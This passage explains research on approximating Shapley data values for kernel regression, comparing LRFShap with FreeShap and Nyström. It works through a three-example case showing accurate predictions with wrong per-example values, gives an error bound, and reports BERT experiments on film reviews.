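These tests show how well LRFShap reproduces FreeShap, but they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the selection test measures the accuracy of a kernel regression on the chosen examples and no network was retrained. A separate test avoids this problem. The researchers changed 10% of the labels at random and looked for them among the lowest-valued examples. LRFShap again performed about as well as FreeShap in most cases, but finding wrong labels requires only a rough ranking.

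### Accurate predictions can hide wrong values

An approximate kernel can give exactly right predictions for the full dataset and still assign the wrong values to individual examples. Suppose three training examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0 with the others, and a test input has kernel values of 0.5 with the first two and 0 with the third. If the first two have labels 1 and −1 and the ridge term is 1, their weights are 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and −0.5, and the prediction is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

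A Nyström approximation that uses only the third example sets the first two examples' kernel values with themselves to zero, because neither overlaps with the third. Their weights double to 1 and −1, but the prediction is still 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The prediction is wrong only when one of the two is missing. With the first example alone, it should be 0.25, but the approximation gives 0.5. For a test label of 1, the approximation doubles the Shapley values of the first two examples, from 0.5 and −0.5 to 1 and −1. It also doubles the estimated effect of removing either one from the full dataset.

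The paper proves that this can happen in larger datasets. In some of them, a Nyström approximation with randomly chosen examples is very likely to preserve the full prediction exactly, while the relative error in the Shapley values of about N^(1/3) examples does not shrink as the dataset grows. Earlier work had shown that Nyström can predict well without closely approximating the whole kernel matrix, but the new result shows that good predictions do not guarantee accurate values for individual examples.

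A close approximation of the whole matrix is enough, however. With a ridge term that grows with the size of the subset, the error in every Shapley value is at most a constant times

‖K − L‖ · (1 + log N)/N,

where L is the approximate matrix and ‖K − L‖ is the largest size of any eigenvalue of the difference. The values add up to the total improvement in performance, so a typical value is itself of order 1/N. Keeping the r largest eigenvalues gives the smallest possible ‖K − L‖ for a matrix of rank r, namely the first eigenvalue left out. This helps only if the eigenvalues fall quickly. In the three-example case they are all equal, and the eigenvector method would do no better than Nyström.

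In experiments with BERT on 2,000 film reviews, the two approximations had similar prediction errors, but the eigenvector method gave more accurate Shapley values. The eigenvector method's errors fell as the rank rose, whereas Nyström's sometimes stopped falling or increased. Choosing the Nyström examples by their importance to the matrix instead of at random gave similar results.

Unlike the Nyström method, LRFShap starts from the complete kernel matrix, so it speeds up the repeated solving but not building the matrix. For larger datasets, one could use matrix-free products to find the leading eigenvectors without building the matrix, as Lin did for a small language model.
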